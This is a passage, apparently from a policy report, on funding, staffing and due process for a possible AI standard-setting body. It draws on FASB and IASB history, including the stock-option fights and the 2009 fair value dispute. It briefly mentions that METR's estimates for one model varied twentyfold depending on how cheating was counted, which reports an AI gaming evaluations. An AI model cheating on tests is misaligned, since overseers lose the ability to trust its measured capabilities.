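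Kurt Hohl, the SEC's chief accountant, repeated the point in December. Speaking as chief accountant and not for the commission, he said that the foundation's wider role must not distract it from funding the IASB (*SEC’s Chief Accountant Speaks on SEC and PCAOB Developments*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025). His remarks also show how much is at stake, since foreign companies listed in the United States are worth over $14 trillion and those that use IFRS standards make up about three-quarters of that. The Monitoring Board, on which Atkins sits, used milder language in the foundation's 2025 annual report, calling for a sound and transparent financial model that supports both boards.

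The foundation's accounts partly support Atkins's worry. The IASB ran a deficit of £1.4 million in 2025 while the ISSB had a surplus of £2.5 million, and the two boards share staff and the attention of the same trustees. But contributors choose which board their money supports, so closing the ISSB would not transfer its income to the IASB. Disclosure Hub's commentator thinks the funding complaint is a cover for hostility to the ISSB. Motives are hard to establish, but Atkins did link the demand for stable funding to a demand about what the foundation should focus on. The foundation lists no US government agency among its funders for 2025. The SEC's influence comes from its control of access to American investors, so a better funding formula would not remove it.

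### The same bill, with five payers

If an AI standard setter needed a budget equal to the FASB's $55.3 million for 2026 and raised all of it equally from five frontier developers it wrote rules for, each would pay about $11.1 million. The same budget spread over 8,706 listed companies would average about $6,400 per company.

The largest payer's share matters more than the average share. We assume the most valuable listed company accounts for 7% of total market value, in line with the recent concentration of the US stock market. For the developers, we consider both an equal split and a split by size, in which the largest is twice as big as each of the next two and four times as big as each of the last two.

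| | Listed companies | Five developers, equal shares | Five developers, shares by size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest payer's share | 7% | 20% | 40% |
| Largest payer's bill | $3.9 million | $11.1 million | $22.1 million |
| Rise in everyone else's bill if it stops paying | 8% | 25% | 67% |

If the largest payer's share is *s*, the others must increase their payments by a fraction *s*/(1 − *s*) to replace it, which is why the last row rises so fast.

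Leading developers could afford any of these sums. But if funding were voluntary, a developer that objected to a proposed rule could put 20% or 40% of the board's budget in doubt with a single phone call, and the staff would know this while drafting. If a developer asked about access, as Enron did, the board would be hearing the question from one of its main funders.

A compulsory fee would help a lot, but only if refusing to pay were expensive. Accounting enforces payment through the audit opinion, and AI has no equivalent. A $1 million fine, the maximum for one violation of California's AI safety law, would cost a company less than an $11 million bill. Five companies can also coordinate far more easily than thousands. They could lobby together for a smaller budget, or argue that they should choose the trustees because they are the only payers. An AI version of the Sarbanes-Oxley rule on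 trustees would therefore have to cover ties to developers as well as to auditors.

People would also argue over the formula for setting fees. Market value is public and hard to fake, but most of the fee for Google's parent Alphabet, for example, would reflect its advertising business. Charging by AI revenue or computing power would tie fees more closely to AI, but would rely on figures that developers report themselves.

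### Other ways to pay

Legislators could fund the body from taxes. Developers would then have no direct hold over its income, and the cost to the public would be trivial. But the body would have to ask for money every year or two from politicians whom the same developers lobby, and a new majority could cut its funding without voting against any of its standards. The dispute over income tax disclosure suggests that even a board that does not depend on appropriations faces this threat.

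Lawmakers could also charge a wider group of companies. The FASB's sister organisation, the Governmental Accounting Standards Board, writes the accounting rules for American states and cities. Brokers who trade those governments' bonds pay its support fee through the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), their self-regulatory organisation. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-08* (2026) says that it will collect about $3.9 million a quarter in 2026 and will not charge firms that would owe less than $25. The brokers who pay are close to the people who read the reports, and because states and cities do not pay the fee, a state that dislikes a rule cannot withhold payment.

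For AI, the equivalent payers might be cloud providers, insurers and large businesses that build on frontier models. Suppose the law capped each of the five developers at 5% of the budget and divided the rest among 2,000 such companies. Each developer would owe about $2.8 million and the others about $21,000 on average. If one developer stopped paying, everyone else's bill would rise by around 5%. A coordinated threat is unlikely because the companies have different interests, although many may never open a safety report and some may side with their suppliers to keep prices down.

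An endowment would remove the need to raise money each year. If the body spent 4% of its fund annually, it would need about $1.4 billion to match the FASB's budget. Donors could not take the money back, and neither a regulator nor a legislature could cut it. An endowment would be hard to start, because the people most able to give that much include AI developers and their investors, who could try to set terms in the founding documents. The fund would also grow with its investments rather than its workload, and a body that never needs to ask anyone for money can go on doing poor work for a long time. A smaller endowment alongside a broad compulsory fee looks more sensible. A fund holding a year or two of expenses would let the board finish an unpopular standard while someone was trying to cut its income.

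## When legislators object: the fight over stock options

A compulsory fee protects a standard setter's income, but Congress can still override one of its standards by law. This nearly happened to the FASB over employee stock options. In 1993 it proposed that companies subtract the cost of these options from their profits, but it dropped the proposal after the Senate voted against it. The FASB tried again a decade later and issued the rule in December 2004, five months after the House voted nearly three to one to stop it.

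### A cost of zero

An employee stock option lets an employee buy a share of the company later at a price fixed today, called the exercise price. If that price is $50 and the share reaches $80, the employee makes $30. If the share falls below $50, the employee doesn't use the option and loses nothing.

Under a 1972 rule, companies measured most options by their intrinsic value, which is the share price on the day of the grant minus the exercise price. Companies usually set the two prices equal, so they recorded no expense for the options.

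Suppose a software company grants its staff one million options when both prices are $50. Their intrinsic value is zero, but an investor would pay good money for the same right, because it can gain a lot and can't fall below zero. The Black-Scholes formula estimates how much:

value = S × N(d₁) − K × e^(−rT) × N(d₂)

d₁ = [ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2)T] / (σ√T), and d₂ = d₁ − σ√T

Here S is the share price, K the exercise price, r the interest rate and T the expected number of years until employees use the options. Volatility, σ, measures how widely the share price swings in a year, and N(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. With a five-year term, 40% volatility, 4% interest and no dividend, d₁ is about 0.67 and d₂ about −0.22. Each option is then worth about $20.60, and the whole grant about $20.6 million. If the staff earn their options over four years, the FASB's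 proposal would cut reported profit by about $5.1 million a year before tax, which is about half the profit of a company that otherwise earned $10 million a year.

The old rule also favored ordinary options over those tied to performance. In a letter to Senator Joseph Lieberman, the FASB (1993) explained that if the share price rose, an option that depended on reaching a sales target created an expense, while an ordinary option did not. Companies therefore had a reason to avoid tying options to performance.

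### The Senate votes both ways

The FASB took up stock option accounting in 1984. Its June 1993 draft would have required companies to disclose the cost of options in the notes to their accounts first, then start subtracting it from profit three years later.

Lieberman, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill that month to bar the SEC from requiring or even permitting such an expense. An accounting institute memo by McCormick (1993) includes the argument that the FASB's approach might be defensible in theory but was needlessly disruptive to jobs and competitiveness. In a November statement (Office of Senator Lieberman, 1993), Lieberman called the board's process a "sham" and urged the SEC to step in. Senator Carl Levin of Michigan had earlier applied the opposite pressure by proposing a law to make companies count the expense.

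Technology companies organised their staff against the proposal. The SEC Historical Society's *"Worthless" Stock Options* reproduces a memo for a Silicon Valley rally in March 1994. The memo warned employees that "7 FASB Bureaucrats" planned to eliminate broad-based option plans. The FASB received more than 700 comment letters, most of them hostile, according to the finance magazine CFO.

On May 3, 1994, the Senate passed two nonbinding resolutions. It voted 94–2 for Levin's resolution, which stated that the FASB's independence should be respected and that Congress should not legislate accounting rules (ProPublica, *Senate Vote 97*). It voted 88–9 for Lieberman's, which urged the FASB to keep the existing treatment of stock options (ProPublica, *Senate Vote 98*). According to the two roll calls, 87 senators voted for both.

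Ten days after the first vote, FASB chairman Dennis Beresford wrote to Levin that the board was "especially heartened" by it and would continue its usual process (Beresford, 1994). He also quoted SEC chairman Arthur Levitt's defence of neutral accounting standards. But Levitt was urging the board to back off, and he later called doing so "the biggest mistake I made" in eight years at the SEC.

Beresford told CFO magazine that the Senate's resolution was a warning shot and that he worried more about Lieberman's legislation, which would have made the SEC redo the whole standard-setting process and effectively put the board out of business. At the time, the FASB depended on donations for about a third of its budget, and the big accounting firms did not support the proposal. The board gave way, although two of its seven members disagreed.

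The October 1995 standard let companies either subtract the estimated value of options from profit or keep using intrinsic value and show in a footnote what their earnings would have been if they had subtracted it. Most chose the footnote. In a release quoted in Accounting Today's *Dickering Around with Stock Options*, the FASB later admitted that opposition had "directly threatened the existence of the FASB as an independent standard setter".

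### The second attempt

Enron's collapse changed the politics of stock options. Its top 29 executives had cashed in more than $1.1 billion of options in the three years before the bankruptcy. According to a senators' statement reported by CFO, former Enron chief executive Jeffrey Skilling told senators in 2002 that Congress's 1994 intervention had let companies like Enron inflate their reported profits.

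Even senators who wanted companies to expense stock options disagreed about how to bring that about. The Congressional Record's *Public Company Accounting Reform and Investor Protection Act of 2002* (2002) shows Senator John McCain complaining that colleagues had blocked a vote on his amendment, which took a firm position on the accounting. Levin wanted only to direct the FASB to review the question and adopt an appropriate rule within a year. The majority leader, Tom Daschle, had voted against Lieberman's resolution in 1994 and opposed McCain's amendment because he thought Congress should not dictate the answer in either direction. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act passed without either amendment, but it gave the FASB its compulsory fee.

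The FASB reopened the project in March 2003. Eight days later two California representatives, the Republican David Dreier and the Democrat Anna Eshoo, introduced H.R. 1372, which would have imposed a three-year moratorium on new option rules. The bill died in committee, partly because some Democrats thought it too kind to executives.

Its successor, H.R. 3574, made a concession to those Democrats by requiring companies to count options granted to their five highest-paid executives, but not anyone else's. Companies would also have to assume that the share price had no volatility. Subcommittee chairman Cliff Stearns objected at the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's hearing, *FASB Proposals on Stock Option Expensing* (2004), that this assumption would probably reduce the options' value to zero. He overstated the effect a little. In our example, each option would still be worth about $9.10,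 because the employee can wait five years before paying the $50. If the top five executives held a fifth of the million options, the company would report a total cost of about $1.8 million under the bill instead of $20.6 million.

The House passed H.R. 3574 on July 20, 2004, by 312 votes to 111, with majorities of both parties, as ProPublica's *House Vote 397* records. The same day, a bipartisan group of senators introduced a resolution defending the FASB. The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee, whose chairman, Richard Shelby, opposed it. Treasury & Risk's *Can Congress Derail Options Expensing* (2004) reported that the Senate was unlikely to take up the bill, and the Senate never did. In December the FASB issued its final rule, Statement 123(R), which requires companies to estimate the value of employee options when they grant them and to deduct that value from profit as employees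 earn the options.

### The case against expensing, and how it held up

Opponents reasonably objected that the cost of employee stock options is hard to measure. The Black-Scholes pricing model suits options that investors trade freely, but employees usually can't sell theirs and may lose them if they leave. In a speech on Vote Smart, *Providing for Consideration of H.R. 3574, Stock Option Accounting Reform Act*, Eshoo called the cost highly speculative and extremely difficult to measure. She also argued that options dilute existing shareholders' stakes, while any cost to the company is uncertain.

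The FASB had answered both objections in 1993. Companies estimate pension costs, bad loans and the useful lives of machines, and boards of directors use option-pricing models to decide how many options to grant. Companies also recognise a cost when they pay for other things with their own shares. Under Lieberman's bill, a company would count the cost of options it used to buy building materials but not of options it used to pay the architect.

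The grant's estimated value in this example depends heavily on the volatility the company assumes. It is about $17.0 million if the company assumes 30% instead of 40%, and about $24.1 million at 50%. Two identical companies could therefore report costs that differ by more than 40%. This makes their accounts harder to compare, but a reader who knows the assumptions can adjust for them. Reporting zero for every company looks more uniform but is wrong for all of them. Stearns said he preferred accounts that were "approximately correct rather than completely wrong".

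The industry also argued that mandatory expensing would hurt recruitment and rank-and-file workers. The Biotechnology Industry Organization's *House Passes Reasonable Stock-option Accounting Reform* (2004) explained that small biotechnology firms often have no product to sell yet and use options to recruit skilled staff. In *Big Four tells reps*, Eshoo told Cheney that 80% of options at the top 100 technology companies went to rank-and-file workers, who would lose out. At a U.S. House of Representatives hearing, an opponent predicted that mandatory expensing would eliminate broad-based option plans.

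The FASB replied that options cost shareholders the same whether or not the accounts show the cost, so a company that gains more from its plan than it costs has no reason to end the plan. It accepted that better information changes behavior, but refused to adjust the information to produce a particular behavior, which it compared to tampering with bathroom scales to make people lose weight. Dreier rejected this position, saying that stock options were a matter of public policy, not accounting. Congress was entitled to help young companies, but it could have given them a tax credit, which would have had a visible cost and hidden nothing from investors.

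As predicted, many companies granted fewer options after the rule took effect. They gave employees restricted stock instead, shares that employees keep if they stay long enough. Microsoft had already made that switch in 2003. The shift suggests that the old accounting had encouraged companies to choose options over other kinds of pay. The broader warnings about Silicon Valley look wrong. Technology companies went on raising money and paying staff in shares, and several became among the most valuable companies in the world. Nobody can observe the start-ups that might have existed under the old rule, but any harm was too small to stop the industry's growth.

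### Money and ideology

Companies that opposed expensing gave money to politicians, which may have influenced the House vote. Bischof, Daske and Sextroh (2018), in *Why Do Politicians Intervene in Accounting Regulation?*, tested both this explanation and ideology. They recorded which of 430 House members had sponsored either bill or voted for H.R. 3574. They scored each member's ideology from past votes and measured corporate ties by campaign contributions from firms that had written to the FASB against expensing, relative to the member's other corporate contributions.

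Legislators who were one standard deviation more conservative were 11.0 percentage points more likely to oppose expensing stock options, and those who received one standard deviation more in contributions were 11.2 points more likely. These are correlations, and firms tend to give to politicians who already agree with them.

Bischof and colleagues compared the sponsors of the two bills to separate the influence of ideology from that of corporate interests. The companies' interests had hardly changed between 2003 and 2004, but the second bill also dealt with executive pay, which many liberals wanted to restrain. Its new sponsors were more liberal than the earlier ones and had about the same corporate ties, so money alone does not explain why they joined. The evidence is suggestive, because the shift in ideology was statistically significant only among members who had sponsored just one of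 the bills.

### Three weeks in 2009

The same researchers studied a second fight over fair value accounting, which requires banks to report some investments at current market prices. When trading in mortgage securities largely stopped in 2008, prices collapsed and banks had to report large losses. The losses also reduced their regulatory capital, the financial cushion that regulators require. Banks argued that prices set in a panic exaggerated the damage and could force them to sell assets, pushing prices down further.

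On September 30, 2008, 65 members of Congress asked the SEC to suspend fair value accounting rules. The bank rescue law passed three days later included a clause on the SEC's power to do so and ordered a study, which concluded that fair value accounting had played little role in the turmoil. The banks kept lobbying. At a House hearing on March 12, 2009, the subcommittee's chairman warned that Congress would act if the standard setters did not. Representative Gary Ackerman pressed the FASB's chairman, Robert Herz, to promise new guidance within three weeks. Herz said he would have to talk to his board, but agreed by the end of the exchange.

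The FASB met the deadline with changes that gave banks more room to use their own estimates in place of market prices and to keep some losses out of reported profit. The president of the American Bankers Association later said that the group had "worked that hearing."

Bischof and colleagues found 503 public statements on the issue and matched each to the politician who made it. In late 2008 the critics were mostly strong conservatives, many of whom saw an accounting change as an alternative to a taxpayer bailout. By the following spring the bailout was settled, and the critics were less conservative on average but had closer ties to the financial industry. The industry supplied an average of 38.7% of their corporate campaign money, compared with 20.9% for the critics of the previous autumn.

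### What protected the FASB, and what an AI rule would face

| | 1994 | 2004 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue | Stock options | Stock options | Banks' investments |
| FASB's funding | Partly donations | Compulsory fee | Compulsory fee |
| SEC's position | Urged retreat | Backed the FASB | Wanted change within weeks |
| Congress | Senate voted 88–9 against the proposal | House voted 312–111 against; Senate did not act | Hearing, no vote on a bill |
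| Result | Footnote disclosure | Rule issued | Rules relaxed |

The compulsory fee may have helped in 2004, but it did not save the rules in 2009. The Senate's 94–2 vote for independence gave the FASB no real protection either. In all three cases, the result matched the SEC's position. Three cases can't prove much, but the pattern makes sense because the SEC's recognition makes the FASB's standards binding.

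The FASB also had more allies in 2004 than in 1994. The four largest accounting firms wrote to Congress in its support, and the IASB was about to require companies to count options as an expense too. About 575 companies, including General Motors and Coca-Cola, had started doing so voluntarily, which made it harder to argue that it couldn't be done. The FASB was also partly lucky that Shelby opposed the bill, since a different committee chairman might have let it through.

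An AI reporting rule would share many of the conditions that made stock options contentious. A few rich companies, most of them in California, would bear the cost, and they could warn that disclosure would hurt smaller developers or help foreign competitors. They would also have a stronger argument about measurement than companies had over stock options. Changing the volatility assumption from 30% to 50% raises the value of the option grant by about 42%, while METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol differed more than twentyfold depending on how METR counted cheating.

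AI safety reports also lack an organised group of readers like the pension funds and other investors who wanted stock options counted as an expense. Insurers and large business customers could become such a group if they come to rely on the reports.

In 2009, politicians cared about banks' reported losses partly because those losses reduced regulatory capital and could trigger intervention. A law that automatically banned the release of any model rated Critical would create a similar incentive. Developers would fight hard over the definition, and legislators who dislike bans would have a reason to join them. A regulator could weaken that incentive by considering the rating along with other evidence before deciding what to do. Legislators who want to spare small developers can exempt them openly, as California's law does by covering only large ones, without changing how anyone measures risk.

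If an AI standard setter does have to retreat, the 1995 footnotes are a good model. Companies that kept options out of profit still had to calculate their value and publish it every year. By 2004 investors had years of figures, and the companies claiming they couldn't value options had already been doing it. An AI board that lost a fight over common risk ratings could still insist that developers publish the underlying scores and test conditions.

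## Staffing a board when the experts work for the companies

Companies campaigned visibly against the FASB's stock option rule, with rallies, political donations and hundreds of letters. An industry can also shape a rule without campaigning, if the only people who know enough to write it have spent their careers in that industry. This is expertise capture, in which a rule comes to reflect an industry's view because the people who write it share the industry's training, used to work for its companies or hope to work for them later. Nobody has bribed or threatened them, and they may believe they are serving the public.

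Capture by funding requires a funder who can withhold money. Lobbying comes from outside the board and usually leaves a record. *Auditor Lobbying on Accounting Standards* (Allen, Ramanna and Roychowdhury, 2014) could cover the FASB's first 34 years because the largest audit firms had put their arguments in letters. Expertise capture is harder to spot, since a former banker who thinks the banks' way of valuing loans is the natural one has no reason to write that down. The banks' way may also be the best one.

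Accounting is prone to the problem because so few people understand the details. Ramanna, in *Thin Political Markets in Accounting and Beyond*, estimates that between five and fifty people in the world truly understand any given accounting issue, and that they tend to have the most money at stake. Much of their knowledge comes from work such as structuring mergers, so a professor can't get it from a textbook. The public rarely takes an interest (stock options were an exception), so politicians and journalists have little reason to speak for it. Ramanna finds no single party to blame, and the insiders involved differ from issue to issue.

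Whether this should be called "capture" is disputed, and one of Ramanna's own examples fits the term poorly. When China was adopting international standards, its state-controlled companies objected to disclosing thousands of pages about their dealings with one another. The IASB badly wanted China to join and relaxed the rule worldwide. The companies seem to have won this change more through China's bargaining power than through the board's need for their knowledge.

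### How the FASB chooses its members

The FASB's trustees recruit its seven members from different professional backgrounds. In January 2026 they advertised for someone who had prepared a company's accounts, for instance as chief financial officer (Bond Case Briefs, *Financial Accounting Foundation Board of Trustees Issue Call for Nominations*, 2026). In November they chose Brent Woodford, who runs accounting and tax at Disney (Umesh, *FAF appoints Disney executive Brent Woodford to FASB*, 2026). King & Spalding's *Financial Accounting Foundation Appoints New FASB Member* (2025) announced the appointment of Catherine Shakespeare, an accounting professor, who joined the board in July 2026. Fred Cannon, who joined in 2021, had been director of research at a firm that covers bank shares.

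Audit firms are well represented on the board. The current chair, Richard Jones, spent more than 30 years at Ernst & Young, Susan Cosper was a partner at PwC, and Hillary Salo, the next chair, was a partner at KPMG. CPA Practice Advisor's *Hillary Salo Tapped as Next FASB Chair* reports that the trustees want another senior partner from an accounting firm to fill Salo's present seat, so the board should still have at least three members from such firms after Jones leaves. Critics quoted by the Shareholder Forum (2020) complained that both the board and its trustees included too few investors, although investors depend most on published accounts.

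Besides making members cut ties with former employers, the foundation examines their personal finances. Lugo reports in *FASB Chair Hopefuls Face a Conflicts Test Tougher Than Congress* that finalists may have to list everything they own and sell any conflicting investments, including shares in individual companies, before their first day. The foundation steers them towards broad funds and limits their outside work. The IASB is less strict. Its members generally disclose a conflict and step aside from the decision.

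Fixed terms make it hard to punish a board member for an unpopular vote. The chair can't serve a second term, but an ordinary member who wants another five years still has to please the trustees.

Temporary posts bring in people with recent practical knowledge. Salo started her career as a FASB trainee and later held a fellowship in the SEC chief accountant's office, according to Ervine (2026). Umesh (2026) reported in *FAF picks Hillary H. Salo as next chair of FASB* that she returned to the FASB from KPMG in 2020 as its technical director. Such a career is excellent preparation for the job, but critics call this back-and-forth movement between an industry and the bodies that write its rules a revolving door.

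The board also has an advisory council of about 37 people, who advise on which projects to take up and in what order. Members can serve up to four one-year terms. *FAF Trustees open nominations for 2027 FASAC intake* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the foundation is looking for hedge fund investors, credit analysts, people responsible for company accounts and partners from audit firms outside the four largest. The council lets the board consult people who still work in the industry without giving them a vote on standards.

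### Do members' backgrounds change the rules?

Allen and Ramanna (2013), in *Towards an Understanding of the Role of Standard Setters in Standard Setting*, tested whether the FASB's members affect the standards it proposes. They collected 149 exposure drafts (proposed standards published for comment) from 1973 to 2007 and recorded the careers and political donations of all 39 people who had served on the board.

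To measure what each draft would do, they used 908 letters about the drafts from the largest audit firms. They looked for complaints that a draft would make accounts less reliable, and for remarks that it would make them more relevant. (Reliability was one of the FASB's two essential qualities until faithful representation replaced it in 2010.) The earlier the point appeared in a letter, the higher the score:

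score = 1 − (position of the first mention ÷ number of words in the letter)

If a firm first complained about reliability at word 100 of a 1,000-word letter, the letter scored 0.9. A letter with no such complaint scored zero.

Boards with more members from investment banking and investment management proposed standards that auditors saw as more relevant but less reliable. When the share of such members rose by one standard deviation, the score for lost reliability rose by about 0.05 and the score for added relevance by about 0.03. These increases were small in absolute terms but equal to 74% and 73% of the average scores, which were only 0.07 and 0.04 because most letters mentioned neither point. The pattern arose partly because members from finance tended to propose fair value accounting, which banks fought in 2009.

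The result did not depend on any one board member. Two research assistants who didn't know the purpose of the study also graded the drafts and found the same pattern, though their grading guide relied partly on whether a draft used fair values. Former auditors made up about 40% of the board on average, and Allen and Ramanna found no link between their share of the board and either score. This is weak evidence that auditors' backgrounds don't matter, because their share stayed fairly steady and because, in some tests, a link appeared when the researchers left out one of two particular members.

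The study can't show that a career in finance caused members to favor fair values. The board had nobody from finance until about the mid-1990s, but by 2007 people from finance held nearly 30% of the seats. The finance industry was growing over the same period and may have influenced both the choice of members and the direction of the rules. The study also doesn't show that the rules got worse, since figures that are more relevant but less reliable may be better overall.

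*The Ideological Homogenization of the FASB* (Chakravarthy, 2014), a draft paper by a doctoral student at Emory University, describes a different kind of narrowing. Chakravarthy compared 762 votes by FASB members on 152 standards with the positions of the organisations that represented their professions. Members who joined after the board completed its first conceptual framework in 1985 voted less like those organisations and more like one another. Chakravarthy linked the change to standards that start from what a company owns and owes, rather than ones that match each year's revenue with the cost of earning it. Members cast 149 votes on 22 later standards involving fair value, and all but one of the dissenters wanted even more use of fair value.

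Chakravarthy could not see how the trustees made their choices and did not rule out other explanations, such as political pressure. But if the finding is right, the independence rules loosened members' ties to their old professions, and the board still ended up with a single view even though its members came from a range of careers.

### Why AI is a harder case

Disney is one of thousands of companies that follow the FASB's rules, so a standard that suited Disney in particular would be hard to write, and people would easily notice it. But an AI standard setter would write rules for about five developers, so almost every vote by a member who had worked for one of them would affect that member's former employer.

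In the earlier example of two hypothetical developers, Larch allowed its model one attempt per question and Osprey allowed five. An engineer from either company would probably think of that company's practice as the normal way to run a test. An engineer who drafted the rule could therefore favor a former employer without meaning to.

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines a plan for federal regulation that OpenAI published in June 2026. Under the plan, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, would test the most capable models before release. Khan argues that a credible tester has to hire people who have worked for frontier developers, because hardly anyone else has the skills, which makes a revolving door "close to unavoidable". OpenAI proposed faster hiring and temporary tours of duty in government but no rules on conflicts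 of interest. Khan also points out that faster hiring does not narrow the gap between government and industry pay. A draft House bill implies roughly $100 million a year for CAISI, and Khan expects the cost of scarce experts to constrain CAISI more than the cost of computing.

Paying researchers in shares makes the conflict worse. Suppose a researcher receives shares worth $4 million and earns them in equal parts over four years. If she leaves after one year to join a standard setter, she keeps $1 million and gives up $3 million, so few people in her position will apply. If her employer lets her keep earning the rest after she leaves, she will be writing rules for a company that still owes her $3 million in shares.

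Age may matter too. Jones, Cannon and Woodford each had about 30 years or more of experience before joining the FASB, and some members may never need another job. Many of the people who know most about testing frontier models are much younger. After five years on a board they would need another job, and the obvious employers would be the companies they had been writing rules for.

Secrecy leaves even fewer people qualified to serve. A professor can work through a proposed accounting rule with published accounts and an invented contract, but AI developers keep secret some of their best methods for drawing out a model's abilities, and former employees may have signed agreements not to reveal them. Some tests can only be run inside the company. Measuring how much a model speeds up a developer's own research, for example, would require the unreleased model, the company's internal tools and records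 of how its staff work.

Khan sees the choice of measures as the industry's most durable source of influence. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would work with developers on ways to measure AI self-improvement, and would rely partly on their measurements. Khan argues that whoever defines the benchmark decides what counts as dangerous, so a neutral law could turn out to be an industry regime. For example, a developer might propose counting only the research projects that a model completes without help. It could then report a low figure even if the model had doubled how fast its staff worked. The developer might honestly prefer this measure because it is easier to collect.

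### What each remedy would cost

Ramanna doubts that new agencies can solve the problem, because business leaders would still have the knowledge. He wants business schools to teach managers to put the public first when they help write the rules. Such teaching would be cheap, but a board can't rely on it when an employee's savings depend on the employer's share price. Other remedies depend less on good intentions.

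The FASB's rule on selling shares is the easiest to copy. An AI board could require members to sell their holdings in developers and their main suppliers, and bar them from earning more shares from former employers. This would shrink the pool of applicants. The board could compensate a recruit for lost shares, but replacing the researcher's $3 million would use more than 5% of a budget the size of the FASB's. Broad funds would still hold Google's parent, Alphabet, but as one company among hundreds.

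Recusal works less well. If three of a board's seven members came from different developers, and each had to sit out every vote on a rule that affected a former employer, all three would miss nearly every vote. The other four would decide without the people the board had hired for their knowledge. Recusal suits narrower decisions, such as whether one developer may leave a method out of its report. For general rules, a limit of one member from each developer would work better.

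A cooling-off period before joining would sacrifice too much competence. Anthropic has recently put out a new release about every ten weeks, so a new member who had waited two years would have missed about ten releases, and their knowledge of testing would be badly out of date. A cooling-off period after leaving the board makes more sense because it weakens members' hope of a reward without depriving the board of their knowledge. The board could make a one-year wait bearable by paying members for it. If seven members each served one five-year term and then received $1 million, the average cost would be $1.4 million a year, or about 2.5% of the FASB's budget.

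Academics bring independence from the companies, and some have skill in statistics or test design that developers lack. They would still need access to unreleased models, and some depend on developers for research funding or computing. Government evaluators are more promising. Staff at the UK's AI Security Institute know several companies' models, which is useful for writing a common rule, while a developer's employee may know only one company's methods. Khan also suggests that with about five developers, government testing might be quicker to set up and easier to keep independent than a new industry of private assessors. But government testers earn less than developers' staff and may hope to work for a developer later.

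Choosing members from all three groups would still not prevent the narrowing that Chakravarthy found, because academics, government testers and developers' staff often come from the same research community and share its assumptions about which tests matter. A board could reserve a seat or two for people from outside that community, such as a medical trial statistician or an insurer who prices rare disasters. They would slow the early meetings, because someone would have to explain what everyone else took for granted.

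Developers will have to help design the tests, no matter who sits on the board. Khan accepts this, but wants a public body to have the final say on the methods, publish them and have someone independent check them. In the self-improvement example, the board could invite every developer to propose measures, have its own staff write the rule, and ask an outside evaluator to try it on at least two companies' models. The trial would probably reveal if a measure failed to count faster work by human staff. But it would take months and require access to internal systems, and the models might be out of date by the time it finished. Work on disclosure rules can go faster. STREAM drew on advice from people at AI companies, and nobody needed to run a company's model.

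## How a standard is made, and how urgent questions are answered sooner

Before a board can vote a rule into force, it has to go through a series of public steps, which accountants call due process. Each step gives outsiders a chance to catch a mistake or expose a bias. The full series usually takes more than a year, so the FASB and the IASB each have a smaller panel for narrow questions that companies need answered sooner.

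### A new rule for crypto assets

Until recently, American companies accounted for bitcoin much as they would for a trademark. They recorded it at cost, wrote it down if the price fell, and did not record any recovery until they sold it. A company that bought bitcoin for $10 million, then watched it fall to $6 million and recover to $15 million, still reported $6 million. The FASB's *ASU 2023-08* (2023) replaced this treatment, and the same company would now report $15 million and include the change in value in its profit.

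The board first had to decide whether to take on the project. In 2021 it asked the public what to work on, and nearly 500 respondents asked for a project on crypto assets. Its staff examined whether the problem was widespread, whether a workable solution existed and whether the project could have clear limits. These checks keep a board from working for years on a problem that few companies have or that nobody can solve. The FASB chooses among many issues; its 2025 consultation raised more than 70, according to The Trusted Professional's *FASB Weighs Feedback on Future Rulemaking Priorities*. But it doesn't apply its criteria rigidly. Lugo (2023), in *New Subtopic for Crypto Assets to be Added to Intangibles Section*, reported that the crypto project went ahead without meeting the usual requirements that an issue be widespread and that companies be handling it differently.

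Some respondents wanted the change because the old accounting hindered the acceptance of crypto assets. The board disregarded this argument, just as it had refused to shape stock option accounting to help start-ups.

The project began in mid-2022 and the board set its initial scope that August, according to JD Supra's *Crypto Gets a Market Value Nod From FASB*. Members debate such choices in public meetings, so any member who favours an industry has to argue for it in front of its critics. Votes at this stage only guide the staff.

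On March 23, 2023, the board published an exposure draft with the reasons for its proposals. A draft lets the people who must apply a rule try its wording on real transactions before it takes effect. The FASB's *Rules of Procedure* (2011) suggest at least 60 days for comments on a major change and at least 25 for a narrower one. In an emergency, the board can consult its trustees and then allow fewer than 15 days.

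The board received 83 letters and reconsidered the main issues in public on September 6, according to Deloitte's *FASB Discusses Proposal on Crypto Assets* (2023). This step, called redeliberation, makes it awkward for a board to ignore the comments it collects. Members then vote by written ballot, and at least four of the seven must approve. All seven approved, and the FASB issued the standard on December 13.

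A finished standard includes the names and objections of any board members who voted against it, and the board's reasons for rejecting the alternatives. For example, the FASB excluded non-fungible tokens from one standard partly because investors had not seen companies holding significant amounts of them. If companies start holding significant amounts, critics can point out that this reason no longer applies.

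Companies had to apply the new rule to financial years starting after December 15, 2024, which gave them a year to change their systems. The last step is a post-implementation review, after a standard has been in use for some time. The costs and benefits of a rule are largely guesses before it takes effect, and the review compares those guesses with what happened.

About 18 months from start to publication is quick. The FASB began a project on interim reporting, which covers companies' quarterly accounts, in May 2014 and took about seven years to publish a first draft. *FASB to Re-Expose Proposal on Interim Disclosure Rules for Public Comment* (Lugo, 2024) reports that the board voted in April 2024 to issue a second draft. It later extended the comment deadline to March 31, 2025 (Deloitte, *FASB Holds November 6 Meeting*, 2024) and issued the final standard that December, more than 11 years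 after the start. The board probably put the project behind others at each step because nobody urgently needed it. Its vice chair described the second draft as a clean-up that would not change practice, so a bitter fight over substance can't have caused the delay.

### Where the IASB is stricter

The IFRS Foundation's *Due Process Handbook* (2026) governs both the IASB and the ISSB. It requires some steps, such as public debate and an exposure draft. A board can skip others, including an early discussion paper, public hearings and trials with companies, but it must explain why to a committee of the foundation's trustees. Before a board issues a major standard, the committee also checks that the board has followed the process, but it cannot question the accounting.

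The international boards also need a larger majority. A board of 14 needs nine votes to issue a standard, a board of 13 or fewer needs eight, and an abstention counts as a vote against. No more than five members of a 14-member board may discuss a technical matter in private, because six members voting together could block a standard.

Once the foundation cuts each board to ten members, a standard will need eight votes unless the foundation also changes the voting rule, so any three members will be able to block it. A small AI board should avoid such a rule, because three members who came from developers could block every standard the developers disliked. Under the FASB's simple majority, they would need a fourth vote.

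### Who writes comment letters, and what the letters change

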